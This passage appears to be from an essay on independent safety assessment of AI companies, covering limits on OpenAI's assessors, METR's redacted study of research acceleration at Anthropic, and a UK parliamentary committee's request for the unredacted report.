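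Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people on an approved list. Von Arx said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Their accounts are especially important for checking logs, since an employee may remember an incident that nobody recorded or that somebody later deleted.

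OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that is only embarrassing.

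### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR deeper access, but the public has seen little of the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study involved about two and a half full-time staff, around fifteen interviews, and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

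Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence left out. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

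METR had already shown why it helps to have an outsider read the originals. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when it summarised a staff survey in its February risk report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

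METR found both problems by comparing the records with what Anthropic had published about them. A Merkle tree would not have revealed either problem, because nobody had altered the records.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since rivals could copy whatever had made Anthropic's research faster, which would add to the rapid progress people were worried about. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary.

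A British parliamentary committee has tested this argument. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the information was commercially sensitive but accepting that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day, in a letter with the same title, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee.

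Byrne's argument is strong, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely. If the committee gets the report, METR can confirm that the copy is genuine. But neither the committee nor METR could be sure that the data Anthropic showed METR was complete and unedited, unless Anthropic had committed to that data before METR arrived.
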